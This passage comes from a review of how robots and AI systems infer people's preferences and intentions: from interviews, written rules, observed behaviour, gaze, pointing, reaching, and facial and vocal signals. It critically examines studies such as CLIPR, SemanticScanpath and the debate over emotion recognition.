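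Written rules also let people read them and find mistakes. In one conversation from the user study, the agent asks whether the person likes a drink with a meal to be cold or hot. The person answers "Cold, always", and later asks it to avoid caffeine after 2 pm. CLIPR's rules include "Always serve drinks cold" and a ban on caffeine "after lunch". The first rule drops the restriction to meals, and the second would deny coffee an hour or more too early to someone who eats at noon. A person could correct both rules quickly. If the model worked from the transcript and misread it in the same way, the person would notice only when the wrong drinks arrived.

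A robot in a home also has to choose when to ask. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that watches through a person's smart glasses and asks about an object while the person is using it, so that a robot can learn, for example, whose mug is whose. Eighteen participants tidied a simulated home under three conditions: deciding for themselves what to teach the robot, answering its questions afterwards, or answering them during the task. When the robot asked questions, participants had less trouble keeping track of what it still needed to know, and when it asked during the task, they had less need to recall the context. Overall workload did not differ significantly. Eleven participants ranked questions during the task first, though some participants complained of interruptions.

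*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) surveyed US participants and found that they usually preferred a direct answer from a language model to a question in return, but were more open to questions when they wanted advice or faced a dilemma. Researchers can simulate users to avoid burdening real people with questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) used simulated users to train a model to ask broad questions first and then more specific ones. But when Li and colleagues compared simulated people with real ones, the simulations were a good guide for articles and email addresses and a poor one for the ethics of stealing bread.

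### Asking about values

An interview about drinks yields preferences, but the one in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) is designed to elicit values. The paper follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, and also wants a place where the two of them can talk intimately. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because only that one is about something the person cherishes.

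The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. They then discussed with GPT-4 what the chatbot should take into account. Many started with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". GPT-4 then asked what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves, or what good thing the rule protects. If they couldn't answer, it asked for a story from their own life or about a person they admire. It checked that each criterion mattered to the person for its own sake and wrote the result on a "values card", which the person could edit. Participants then read stories about somebody moving from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers used these votes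 to link the cards into a "moral graph", which shows which values people consider wiser in which contexts.

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph. Those who began with an ideological slogan were as satisfied as the rest. Participants were just as likely to endorse a card written for a different question (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%). The interviews may have identified values that apply across situations, as the researchers hoped, or the cards may have been general enough to suit almost anything.

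All of these figures measure whether people approve of a description. A person can approve of a description and dislike what a machine does with it. For example, someone might agree that a robot should "keep a polite distance" and then find that it takes too long to get around a table. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at pictures and said how fast a robot should move there and how far it should stay from people. Language models turned the answers into rules and numerical weights. The participants assessed the rules and the explanations, but the robot did not drive by those weights during the user study.

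### Wrong about the reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the classic evidence against trusting people's explanations of their choices in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices and offer whatever cause seems plausible.

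This makes it harder for a robot to correct one source of evidence with another. The person in the earlier example takes whichever vessel is nearer, and the mug is always nearer. If asked about it, they may well say that they like the mug's handle. Their choices and their explanation then agree, but both mislead the robot.

Asking a follow-up question didn't help with the stockings, because that question was also about causes. Questions about particular cases seem to work better. A person can judge an email address without knowing what rule they are following. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted "user@domain.edu". In that part of the study, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written paragraphs than with no information, though this could be noise. Of the interviews, only those built on edge cases improved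 the predictions significantly over no information.

People also notice how much they have left out when they see test cases. Participants who wrote paragraphs about articles rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and lowered that to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For paragraphs about the ethics of stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

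Checking behaviour can also expose a false explanation, but only if the circumstances vary. Otherwise, more observation repeats the error. For example, a robot could put the glass nearer for a week to find out whether the person likes the mug or just the shorter reach.

A values interview asks people what they pay attention to when they choose, and the resulting values card can be wrong about why they acted but still right about how they would like a machine to act for them. The shoppers who chose stockings by position would not have listed position on a values card, but presumably they didn't want to choose that way either. Such a card would be a poor basis for predicting what they will do next.

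### Preferences that depend on the question

Misreporting assumes that there is a settled preference to report. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that cast doubt on this. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
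| Bigger bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

Participants first chose between the two bets in each pair, and later named a price for each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize every time they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that people pay most attention to the odds when choosing, but when naming a price they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough. A robot could therefore infer opposite preferences from the same person depending on whether it asked which option they wanted or how much each was worth to them.

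Li and colleagues checked whether their interviews changed people's minds, and found some evidence that they didn't. For each test case, about the same share of people answered "yes" after an interview as after writing a paragraph. But this compared groups, so individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Everyone also judged the test cases in the same yes-or-no format, so the check could not have detected a reversal like the one with the bets, which appeared only because the format changed.

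Interviews about values probably leave more room for influence. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a better idea of what was important to them, which could mean that the interview uncovered a value or helped create one. The stories about people becoming wiser are particularly worrying because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

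A robot can detect this problem by asking for the same ranking in two different ways. If the answers agree, the robot has some reason to rely on them. If they conflict, a third question might support one of them, but its format would add its own bias. Watching behaviour doesn't resolve the conflict either, since an actual choice resembles one of the two formats. In such cases there is probably no stable preference for the robot to learn, and it would do better to leave each decision to the person.

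### What people leave out

People also leave out things they know, such as the laptop that the tea will pass over. CLIPR might not ask about the laptop, because it looks for differences between the options in its sample requests, and there may be no laptop in any of them.

Past behaviour can fill some of these gaps. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, tested whether models can infer unstated household preferences. They built 5,000 problems in a simulator. In each, the model observes three episodes of a user's behaviour and then receives an incomplete instruction in a new scene. "Prepare an apple", for example, doesn't say whether to wash or cut the apple, or where to put it. The episodes show several habits at once, so the model must also work out which one is relevant to the instruction. The main experiments covered rules for handling and storing things (eggs in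 the fridge or in the pantry) and rules about order (wipe the surface before putting things down).

The first measure was how often a model correctly named the preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched video, while GPT-5.5 read an exact log of the actions and objects:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | GPT-5.5, log |
|---|---|---|
| Handling and storage, with the three episodes | 63% | 92% |
| Handling and storage, without them | 32% | 82% |
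| Order, with the three episodes | 52% | 78% |
| Order, without them | 14% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 could guess 82% of the handling and storage preferences without any evidence about the user, so its 92% is less impressive than it looks. Most of these preferences were evidently close to common sense. Preferences about order are a better test, and the episodes raised its accuracy on these from 19% to 78%. The gap between the two models suggests that a real robot, which has to rely on cameras, would lose much of that gain. Gemini's accuracy on order was 68% in the room where the episodes took place and 52% elsewhere, so part of what it had learned was tied to the room.

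The second measure was the number of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's plan into the correct one, so forgetting to wash the apple counts as 1. For handling and storage, where correct plans averaged about 16 steps, Gemini's plans were off by 8.7 when it planned straight from the video, 4.3 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.2 when it was given the correct preference. For tasks with a required order, with plans of about 36 steps, the errors in the same three conditions were 24.5, 12.6 and 10.2. So almost all the difficulty in handling and storage is in finding out what the person prefers, while tasks with a required order remain hard even when the model knows the preference. Prompting the model to consider preferences silently also helped substantially, so most of the benefit of writing the preference down came from making the model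 consider preferences at all.

Unlike real users, the simulated users always follow their rules. A person who keeps eggs in the fridge may put them in the pantry one day because the fridge is full, and three episodes are too few to tell an exception from a habit. It may be better to use behaviour to decide what to ask, as Hu and colleagues' system does when it detects somebody pouring coffee into a mug it has no information about.

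People leave out other things on purpose. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Harold Sigall and Richard Page had white American students rate how well a list of traits described Black Americans. Some of the students were attached to a fake machine that they believed could read their true attitudes from their muscles. These students gave less favourable descriptions than the others, which suggests that the others had been polite. Follow-up questions help little, because the person can conceal the answer again. Observing the person might work, but somebody who hides an illness or a birthday present from a household robot usually has a reason, and a robot that found out anyway would be acting against their wishes.

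Checking stated preferences against behaviour can also overrule people who are telling the truth. Suppose someone tells CLIPR that they want to cut down on coffee and have tea in the morning. They have accepted coffee on 18 of the last 20 mornings and asked for tea on the other two. The old rule, "offer coffee", fits 90% of those decisions and the new one fits 10%, so the system would reject the revision and keep offering coffee. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable and designed the check to catch errors in elicitation, so it would count the person's resolution as an error.

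## Gaze, gesture and movement as evidence of the next action

People move their eyes and hands whether or not they speak, and these movements often show which object they will use next before they mention it.

### From glances to goals

People see sharply only in the middle of their view, in a patch about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. Someone who wants to grasp a mug by the handle therefore has to look at the handle, and the eyes usually reach it in under a tenth of a second, while the arm takes several times as long. In 1999, the vision scientist Michael Land and his colleagues recorded three people making tea and found that their eyes reached each object about half a second before their hands began to handle it. *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* proposes using this lead in joystick-controlled robots that guess the user's goal and help achieve it.

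People's gaze is tied less closely to their hands in some tasks than in others. *Gaze-action coupling, gaze-gesture coupling, and exogenous attraction of gaze in dyadic interactions* studied pairs of people copying a Duplo model together. Their gaze followed their own hands more closely than anything else, but knowing what the hands were doing only slightly improved estimates of where they were looking. An observation model for gaze needs this estimate, the probability of a look given an action. The paper suggests that the estimate works best in constrained tasks where one manual action quickly follows another.

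An eye tracker typically films the eye while shining infrared light on it, which leaves a bright reflection on the cornea. When the eye turns, the pupil moves more than the reflection does. After the person has looked at a few known points for calibration, the tracker can therefore calculate the direction of gaze from the distance between the two. Software then divides these directions into *fixations*, when the eye rests on one spot, and *saccades*, the quick jumps between them, and matches each fixation to an object in the scene. A tracker that is accurate to half a degree is off by about 5 mm on a table 60 cm away, which is good enough to tell whether someone is looking at a mug or a glass.

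Bayes' rule can combine the evidence from several fixations. Suppose again that people look at the object they want with probability 0.7 and at the other one with probability 0.3. If a person looks at the mug, the mug again and then the glass, and the looks are independent, the probability that they want the mug is 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 0.7. The glance at the glass cancels one of the glances at the mug. This calculation ignores how long each look lasted and which came last, though both matter.

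In *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (2015), Huang, Andrist and colleagues trained a classifier on such details instead of writing down an observation model. They seated 13 pairs of strangers at a table with 23 sandwich ingredients. One person asked for 15 ingredients, one at a time and without pointing, while the other built the sandwich. They then swapped roles. Both wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers discarded requests with too much missing gaze data, which left 276 requests.

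For each ingredient, the classifier used the number of glances before the request, the length of the first glance, the total looking time, and whether it was the last ingredient the customer had looked at. It predicted the requested ingredient 76% of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the customer named it. Random guessing would have been right 4% to 11% of the time, depending on how many ingredients were left. But picking the last ingredient the customer had looked at was right 65% of the time, so the rest of the gaze history added only 11 percentage points. Total looking time was the most informative of the four features.

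Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, then had a robot arm act on these predictions. Participants ordered smoothies from the arm, choosing five fruits for each from a menu of 12. The robot used the classifier from the sandwich study and updated its prediction about 30 times a second. To avoid reacting to every glance, it calculated its confidence by summing its last 15 predictions (about half a second), with each multiplied by 0.75 for every step back in time. If the confidence reached 0.36, the robot planned a movement towards the predicted fruit. At 0.43 it started to move, going further the more confident it was. It grasped a fruit only after the person had asked for it.

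This robot was faster than one that waited for each request, by 2.5 seconds on average and by up to 3.4 seconds. A predictor that is wrong a quarter of the time is good enough for moving an arm halfway to a drink, since a mistake wastes only the time it takes to turn back, but it would be a poor basis for handing somebody the drink.

### Giving the glances to a language model

These classifiers had no information about what the objects were for. By 2025, several groups were giving a large language model the person's words and a record of their gaze, so that the model could also use its general knowledge of objects such as cereal and bowls.

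Menendez, Gienger and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticScanpath*, write the gaze record as text. Their system doesn't track the eyes at all. It uses the direction of the head, and lists any object that stays within 8 degrees of that direction for at least a tenth of a second, with the time spent on it. GPT-4 receives this list with the transcribed request and can look up which objects are on the table. The researchers tested three requests at a breakfast table and three at a table with drinks, and counted how often the model named the right objects:

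| Request | Right objects | Speech only | Speech and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with "this" | Cereal box and large bowl | 0% | 92% |
| Pass "that bottle" | Milk | 78% | 100% |
| Some sugar | Small bowl | 0% | 56% |
| Something to drink | Cola, not Cola Zero | 9% | 86% |
| Use "this glass" | Red glass | 18% | 100% |
| Ice cubes | Bowl | 5% | 77% |

The sugar and the ice were the hardest because the model had to infer that a container held them. Accuracy averaged 85% across the six requests with the full gaze record. It fell to 72% without the durations of the glances, but only to 84% when the researchers shuffled their order. When the model was wrong, people had spent more time facing objects they didn't need.

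The improvement over speech is less impressive than it looks, because speech alone could hardly settle these requests. The participants, seven coworkers, were also unusually cooperative in how they used their gaze. They practised aiming at objects as if pointing with their noses. During the test they were told to look at the relevant objects, and they repeated the request if the system missed a target. The researchers then recombined the recordings into 343 artificial dialogues per table. The 86% for the cola is the score the model would get if it interpreted six of the seven people correctly every time.

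Lai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FAM-HRI*, address the question of *which* glances count. Their participants wore glasses that recorded speech and eye movements. When someone says "put the apple there", a language model picks out the words "apple" and "there", and the system examines only the gaze during each word. It then chooses the object

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i \sum_{n=0}^{N} e^{\alpha(n-N)}\, \lVert g_n - p_i \rVert$$

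where $g_n$ is the gaze point at step $n$, $p_i$ is the centre of object $i$, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the latest points. In other words, it picks the object that the gaze stayed closest to, especially towards the end of the word.

In the main test, 32 people each made ten selections from a group of nine lookalike pawns standing 15 cm apart. The system got 96% right. Two systems that used only language got 12% and 36%, since users had to describe a pawn by its row and column, and one that combined speech with pointing got 94%. Gaze was therefore much better than words for this task and about as good as pointing, and people who can't lift an arm can use it. Lai and colleagues also report the shortest interaction times, but these evidently leave out computing time, because their figure for a simple request is 1.3 seconds and the language models alone took an average of 1.6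 seconds per command.

Rüppel, Rudenko and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction*, let people walk around instead of sitting at a table. GPT-4o-mini receives the transcribed words, a description of the scene, the names and positions of the objects, and the name of the object the person is looking at. The system gathers this information after it finishes transcribing, which includes waiting three seconds in case the speaker continues. If the person has looked away by then, the model may get the wrong object. In public demonstrations, the system also missed objects that people looked at from far away or at a sharp angle.

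A study with 29 people compared this robot with one that followed a script. Participants were more confident about their performance with the language-model robot (5.6 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but usability ratings did not differ significantly. The comparison doesn't show whether gaze helped, because the scripted robot lacked both gaze input and the language model. All three systems used language models that their developer has since replaced. Newer models may reason better about containers, but they would still lack any glances the tracker missed.

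### Pointing and reaching

A pointing gesture defines a ray, meaning a line that starts at the body and continues into the room. If the ray starts at the eye $e$ and passes through the fingertip $f$, its points are $e + t(f - e)$ for positive $t$. The robot measures the angle $\theta_i$ between this ray and the line from the eye to each object, and can turn the angles into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid \text{ray}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) P(i)$$

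Here $\sigma$ is the typical angular error. Suppose $\sigma$ is 5 degrees, the mug and the glass are 20 cm apart, and the ray goes straight through the mug. From 2 m away, the glass is 5.7 degrees off the ray, and the mug's probability is 0.66. From 4 m away, the glass is only 2.9 degrees off, and the probability falls to 0.54. Pointing therefore indicates a region of the room but often not a single object in it. Chen and colleagues give a similar reason for relying on gaze and speech in their handover system, since the objects are far away and body pose alone is too uncertain.

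Extending the wrong line from a pointing gesture is worse than random error because averaging over more gestures won't correct it. Oliver Herbort and Wilfried Kunde reported in 2016 that people who point tend to place the fingertip on the line from their eye to the target, whereas onlookers tend to extend the line of the arm. Suppose a person with eyes at 1.6 m, shoulders at 1.4 m and an arm 0.7 m long points at a mug 3 m away on a counter 0.9 m high. If the fingertip covers the mug in their view, the line from shoulder to fingertip passes about 65 cm above the mug, so a robot that follows the arm will look for the mug on the wall.

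Reaching gives evidence even when the person isn't trying to communicate. The robot can assume that people prefer short paths and ask how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each possible goal. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with a longer path as a lower reward:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\,L + d(q, G) - d(s, G)\,]\big)\, P(G)$$

$L$ is the distance the hand has travelled from its start $s$ to its current position $q$, and $d$ is the straight-line distance. The roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa used a formula of this kind in 2013. Suppose the mug and the glass are each 50 cm from the hand and 30 cm apart, $\beta$ is 0.5 per centimetre, and the hand heads straight for the mug. After 10 cm, the path would be a 2.2 cm detour for someone who wanted the glass, and the probability that the person wants the mug is 0.75. After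 25 cm, the detour is 7.8 cm and the probability is 0.98.

People's arms don't move in straight lines, so other systems learn the typical shape of a reach from recordings. Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino and Julie Shah reported in 2015 that their system identified the right target at least 70% of the time, on average, from the first third of the movement, which lasted less than half a second. A robot arm can't do much in the time left, but it can keep out of the way. Huang and Mutlu describe an earlier robot that predicted a person's target so that it could reach for a different one.

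### Whether a person wants the robot at all

A robot that isn't yet working with anyone, such as one in a hotel lobby, first has to work out who wants its help and who is only walking past. In *MINT-RVAE*, Mohsen and Safa (2025) built a detector for this that needs only an ordinary camera. They filmed ten people in a library, a corridor and a cafeteria, and each person pressed a button when they decided to interact with the robot. The 88 recordings contain about 12,600 frames, roughly 30% of which show someone who intends to interact.

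For each frame, software extracts the positions of 17 points on the body and a probability for each of seven facial emotions. A neural network then estimates the probability of intent from 15 frames at a time. Because examples of intent are scarce, Mohsen and Safa generate artificial ones. They train a second network to compress each short sequence of poses, emotions and labels into a few numbers and rebuild the sequence from them. They then generate new sequences by feeding random numbers into the half of the network that does the rebuilding.

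Mohsen and Safa score the detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with intent gets a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. The best version reached 0.95, almost all of it from posture. With the same type of network and no artificial data, body points alone scored 0.947, facial emotions alone 0.676, and the two together 0.944. Mohsen and Safa present the combination as an advantage, but these figures don't show one for their best network. The artificial data made more difference in the cafeteria, where two people were in view and the network had seen no such scenes in training. They raised the score there from 0.856 to 0.932, although this test had only 11 recordings. Gaze may be a more useful addition than emotion. Mohsen and Safa cite work by Arreghini and colleagues (2024) in which adding gaze to posture raised AUROC from about 0.845 to 0.912.

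In a follow-up, *Real-Time Human-Robot Interaction Intent Detection Using RGB-based Pose and Emotion Cues* (Mohsen and Safa, 2025) tested the detector on a robot head with a different camera and a cheap processor. Eight people each did four trials, in which they either approached the robot to interact or walked past. The robot detected the person's intent in all 15 trials where they wanted to interact and wrongly responded in 3 of the 17 where they didn't (91% accuracy).

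About half of these trials involved a person who wanted to interact. In a real shopping centre, about 3.6% of people do, according to field studies that the paper cites. If the robot's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly greet 36 of 1,000 passers-by and wrongly greet about 170, so only about one greeting in six would go to somebody who wanted it. The figure of 170 is a rough estimate because it is based on only three errors. A mistaken greeting does little harm, but a robot that approached all 206 people would be a nuisance.

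### When a look means something else

In most of these tests, researchers asked people to look at what they wanted or to approach when they wanted something. Outside the laboratory, people also look at things they don't want to use.

People sometimes look at an object because they want to avoid it. In a 2001 experiment, the physiologist Roland Johansson and his colleagues had people pick up a bar and press a switch with it. The participants almost always looked at the places where they would make contact, and sometimes also at an obstacle in the way. In the kitchen example, a look at the hot tea in front of the glass is therefore ambiguous, because the person may want the tea or may only want to reach past it. The reach can resolve this, since a hand that curves around the tea is probably heading for the glass. But by then the robot has lost most of the advance notice that gaze provides,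 and a model that is based on straight paths may misinterpret the curve too.

Staring at one thing while thinking of another is particularly likely to mislead classifiers like that of Huang and colleagues, because total looking time is their most informative feature. The method of Lai and colleagues is safer because it uses gaze only during the relevant words. A robot that acts before anyone has spoken can't use speech to filter gaze in this way, which is a good reason to limit it to actions it can easily undo.

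When someone is searching, the last object they looked at is usually the last one they rejected. Looking time helps, provided that people pass quickly over what they don't want. Intent is harder to infer when someone is still choosing. Huang and colleagues point out that customers look at ingredients partly to decide, so 1.8 seconds before a request there may be no intent to detect yet, and a robot arm that moves towards the mango might influence the decision. The language model in the study by Menendez and colleagues treated a longer look at the cola as a sign of preference, but people also look longer at a label they are trying to read.

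Finally, people look at the robot, often just to see what it is doing. The participants in the Duplo study also watched their partner's hands, though less closely than they watched their own. A detector of intent to interact can easily mistake this kind of watching for intent. In one of the follow-up's example trials, the estimated probability of intent peaked at 0.85 when the person turned to face the robot directly. Someone who stops to see which way a robot is about to roll faces it in the same way. The trials didn't test for that, since the people in them either approached the robot or walked past.

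A robot that interprets gaze, gesture and movement correctly can predict which object a person is about to use, often what they will do with it, and roughly when, from a fraction of a second to a couple of seconds ahead. When the person in the kitchen passes over the dirty mug to save water, their eyes rest on the mug, then move to the glass, and their hand follows. A robot that predicts this well would have the glass ready in time. But someone who dislikes the mug, or is leaving it for a guest, would make the same movements, and these people will want different things once the mug is clean.

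## Faces, voices and posture: what social signal processing measures

Someone who passes over the mug because they dislike it might wrinkle their nose, while someone leaving it for a guest probably wouldn't. Both make the same hand movements, but a robot that could interpret faces might tell them apart. The field that tries to build such machines is called *social signal processing*. Vinciarelli, Pantic and Bourlard (2009), in *Social signal processing*, say it aims to enable computers to sense and understand signals such as attention, politeness and disagreement.

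Social signal processing distinguishes a *behavioural cue*, a measurable piece of nonverbal behaviour such as a raised brow or a pause, from a *social signal*, the attitude or social meaning that one or more cues convey in context. Vinciarelli and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of two people in silhouette. A viewer can't see their faces but can recognise disagreement or aggression from their posture, voices, mutual gaze and the distance between them. No single cue would be enough, since people also lean in close to share a secret.

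The same cue can also convey opposite signals. *Bridging the Gap Between Social Animal and Unsocial Machine*, a later survey by Vinciarelli, Pantic and colleagues, gives the example of a woman copying another's head movements across a table. If both are relaxed and laughing, they are probably close friends. If they are in a luxurious office and the older one sits in a large armchair, it may be a job interview, with the younger woman trying to please. The survey also classes mimicry as an "honest signal" that people can't fake, which is hard to reconcile with its interview example.

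### From recording to interpretation

Suppose the robot puts a glass in front of someone, who pauses and then says "fine" in a flat voice. "Fine" means they accept the glass, but the pause and the tone suggest they don't want it. Vinciarelli, Pantic and Bourlard divide the machine's task into four steps: recording the scene, detecting the people in it, extracting and interpreting their cues, and using the context.

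The choice of sensors limits the analysis that follows. Sensors attached to the body give cleaner data than a camera across the room, but people may behave differently while wearing them.

The machine then has to work out whose face or voice it has recorded. For sound, this is called *speaker diarization*. A typical method in 2009 removed the stretches without speech, compared neighbouring intervals of two or three seconds, and marked a change of speaker where neighbours differed most. It then grouped the intervals that sounded like the same voice. A single "fine" is much shorter than these intervals, so the method could easily attribute it to somebody else in the kitchen.

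The main vocal features are pitch, loudness, speed and silence. Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and software usually estimates it from windows of about 30 milliseconds. The software measures loudness by squaring the sound samples and adding them up, and it can measure speed by counting vowels per second. Silence is easy to detect but hard to interpret, because people pause when they are struggling to find a word, planning a sentence or deliberately ignoring someone. Interruptions can indicate a dispute, but speakers overlap for up to 10% of the time even in normal conversation.

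Distance is another cue. In western Europe and the United States, people generally let only family and close friends within half a metre, stand up to 1.2 m from people they know well, and stay one to two metres away in formal dealings. But people also move closer for practical reasons, so someone standing 40 cm from a kitchen robot may just be trying to reach the sink.

Researchers can describe a facial expression by its movements or by its meaning. The *Facial Action Coding System* describes only the movements, which it divides into numbered *action units*, the smallest movements an observer can see. Unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A coder can record unit 4 without deciding whether the person is angry or trying to read small print.

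Software can do this coding, though less well outside the laboratory. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reports that software agrees with expert coders over 90% of the time when faces are posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 competition with more varied images, the accuracy of 38 algorithms was below 83%. Their F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real movements detected, was below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 is more informative here because most action units are absent from most pictures. A program that never reports a movement present in one picture in ten is 90% accurate but has an F1 of 0. Software has presumably improved since 2017, but even perfect coding would give the robot only a record of facial movements, such as a lowered brow.

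A smile can be polite, contented, ironic, sympathetic or a greeting. To tell which, a machine needs information about where the person is, what they are doing, who else is there and what has just happened. Vinciarelli, Pantic and Bourlard found that most systems of the time used no such contextual information.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier that turns cues into signals learns from labelled examples, and what its output means depends on who supplied the labels. The labels often come from observers. For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues trained a neural network on clips from public videos in which annotators had marked expressions such as amusement, awe and anger. The annotators received no training, examples or definitions. Cowen and Prasad explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the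 Globe* (2021) that the goal was to capture how an average person would perceive each expression.

A system trained in this way learns what observers perceive, which may differ from what the person feels. The usual accuracy test can't reveal the difference, because observers also labeled the test clips. Suppose the person was annoyed in 20 of 100 clips, and observers label 30 clips "annoyed", including 12 of those 20. A system that copied the observers perfectly would score 100%, but only 12 of the 30 clips it labeled "annoyed" (40%) would show someone who was annoyed, and it would miss 8 of the 20 that did.

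Another method is to tell people which emotion to show, so that the label is known in advance. Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces came closer to the stereotypes than spontaneous ones did, so a system trained on posed faces learns what people believe anger looks like. Le Mau and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied photographs of actors responding to written scenarios and found that their faces varied widely and did not all match the stereotypes. According to TNW's *Emotion recognition AI can't determine how people feel*, volunteers who saw only the faces gave judgments that did not reliably match those of volunteers who also saw the scenarios.

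Researchers can also ask the people in the recordings how they felt. The answers come from the people who had the emotions, but someone can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words.

Finally, the label can be an event that happened, so nobody has to judge what a tone of voice meant. Vinciarelli, Pantic and Bourlard describe work by Alex Pentland's group at MIT that predicted the outcomes of salary negotiations, job interviews and speed dates with over 70% accuracy. The predictions relied on features of the voice such as how much energy people put into speaking and how far they imitated each other. Mohsen and Safa's participants gave a similar kind of label by pressing a button when they decided to approach the robot. Such labels are good for predicting the same kind of event, but a system that can predict whether a negotiation will succeed has not necessarily learned what either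 side wanted from it.

### The dispute over facial expressions

Many systems for reading faces rely on the assumption that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression. Barrett and colleagues tested this assumption against the published evidence. They examined how often the expected expression appears when people feel the emotion (*reliability*) and how rarely it appears when they don't (*specificity*). A robot needs both to infer anger from a scowl, because together they make up the observation model for scowls.

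Barrett and colleagues found that reliability was weak, drawing on Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols's pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% for individual emotions. Barrett estimated that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, according to the Waisman Center (2019) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Her later opinion article, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, republished by Pocket, gives about 35%, but that includes partial scowls. By either estimate, most angry people in these studies were not scowling. They might cry, smile or widen their eyes instead.

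Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion. The known examples suggest it is low. People scowl when they concentrate, not only when they are angry. A smile that also raises the cheeks (action units 6 and 12 together) is supposed to show genuine happiness, but people can produce it on purpose. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with someone. In another study, 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interaction with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

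The pooled figures also depend on what counts as an expression. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) updated their analysis and found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The average correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

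Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is up to one and a half times as large as a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in earlier reviews of social and personality psychology. This is a fair defence of the theory that emotions influence faces, which can be right even if emotion is only one cause among many, but an association of this size doesn't help a robot much. If the strengths of expression and emotion both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that someone whose expression is stronger than average also has a stronger emotion than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

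Defenders of the basic emotions also have explanations for the missing expressions, which Le Mau and colleagues summarize as social rules about what to show, suppression of feelings, differences in facial muscles and culture, and measurement error. Some of this is surely true. Researchers in these studies established that people were angry by asking them or by assuming that a situation would anger them, and mistakes there would make the link between emotion and expression look weaker than it is. But the reason an annoyed person isn't scowling makes little difference for a robot, because its camera records the same face whether the person is hiding their annoyance or never scowls.

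The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Cowen and colleagues, who had far more data. They trained their network on about 187,000 clips of one to three seconds, then applied it to six million videos from 144 countries. Other networks identified the context of each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. For one set of three million videos, these networks used the pictures as well as the titles and descriptions, while for the other they used only text, so that faces could not influence how they identified the context.

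All 16 expressions were associated with particular contexts in similar ways around the world. Faces that the network labelled as awe appeared more often with fireworks, triumph with sport, and pain with weightlifting. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression went with each context in one region and checked how well the pattern matched the others. The patterns were 70% preserved across 12 regions. This figure measures how similar the associations were, not how many people make the same face in a given context. An expression could be rare at weddings in every region but still more common there than in other contexts, and the pattern would be perfectly preserved.

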